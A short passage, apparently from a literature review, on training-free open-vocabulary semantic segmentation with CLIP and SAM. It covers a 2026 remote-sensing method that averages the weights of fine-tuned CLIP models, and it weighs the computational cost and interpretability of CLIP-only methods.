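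Heidarianbaei, Dorozynski and colleagues (2026) avoid further training for a similar reason in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation in Remote Sensing via Hierarchical Attention Masking and Model Composition*. They found that versions of CLIP fine-tuned on aerial images still struggle with classes outside their training data. Their method averages the weights of two such models, which others had already fine-tuned. It then uses SAM's masks to restrict attention in the last six layers, with large regions first and smaller ones later.

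The methods that use only CLIP also add little computation to a system that already runs it. GCLIP, for example, adds 4.5 seconds for the whole of VOC. These methods are also useful for studying CLIP, because they show what it represents at each patch, which a mask from SAM 3 does not. Patch contributions remain more direct for explaining a particular classification, since they add up to the attention heads' part of the score.
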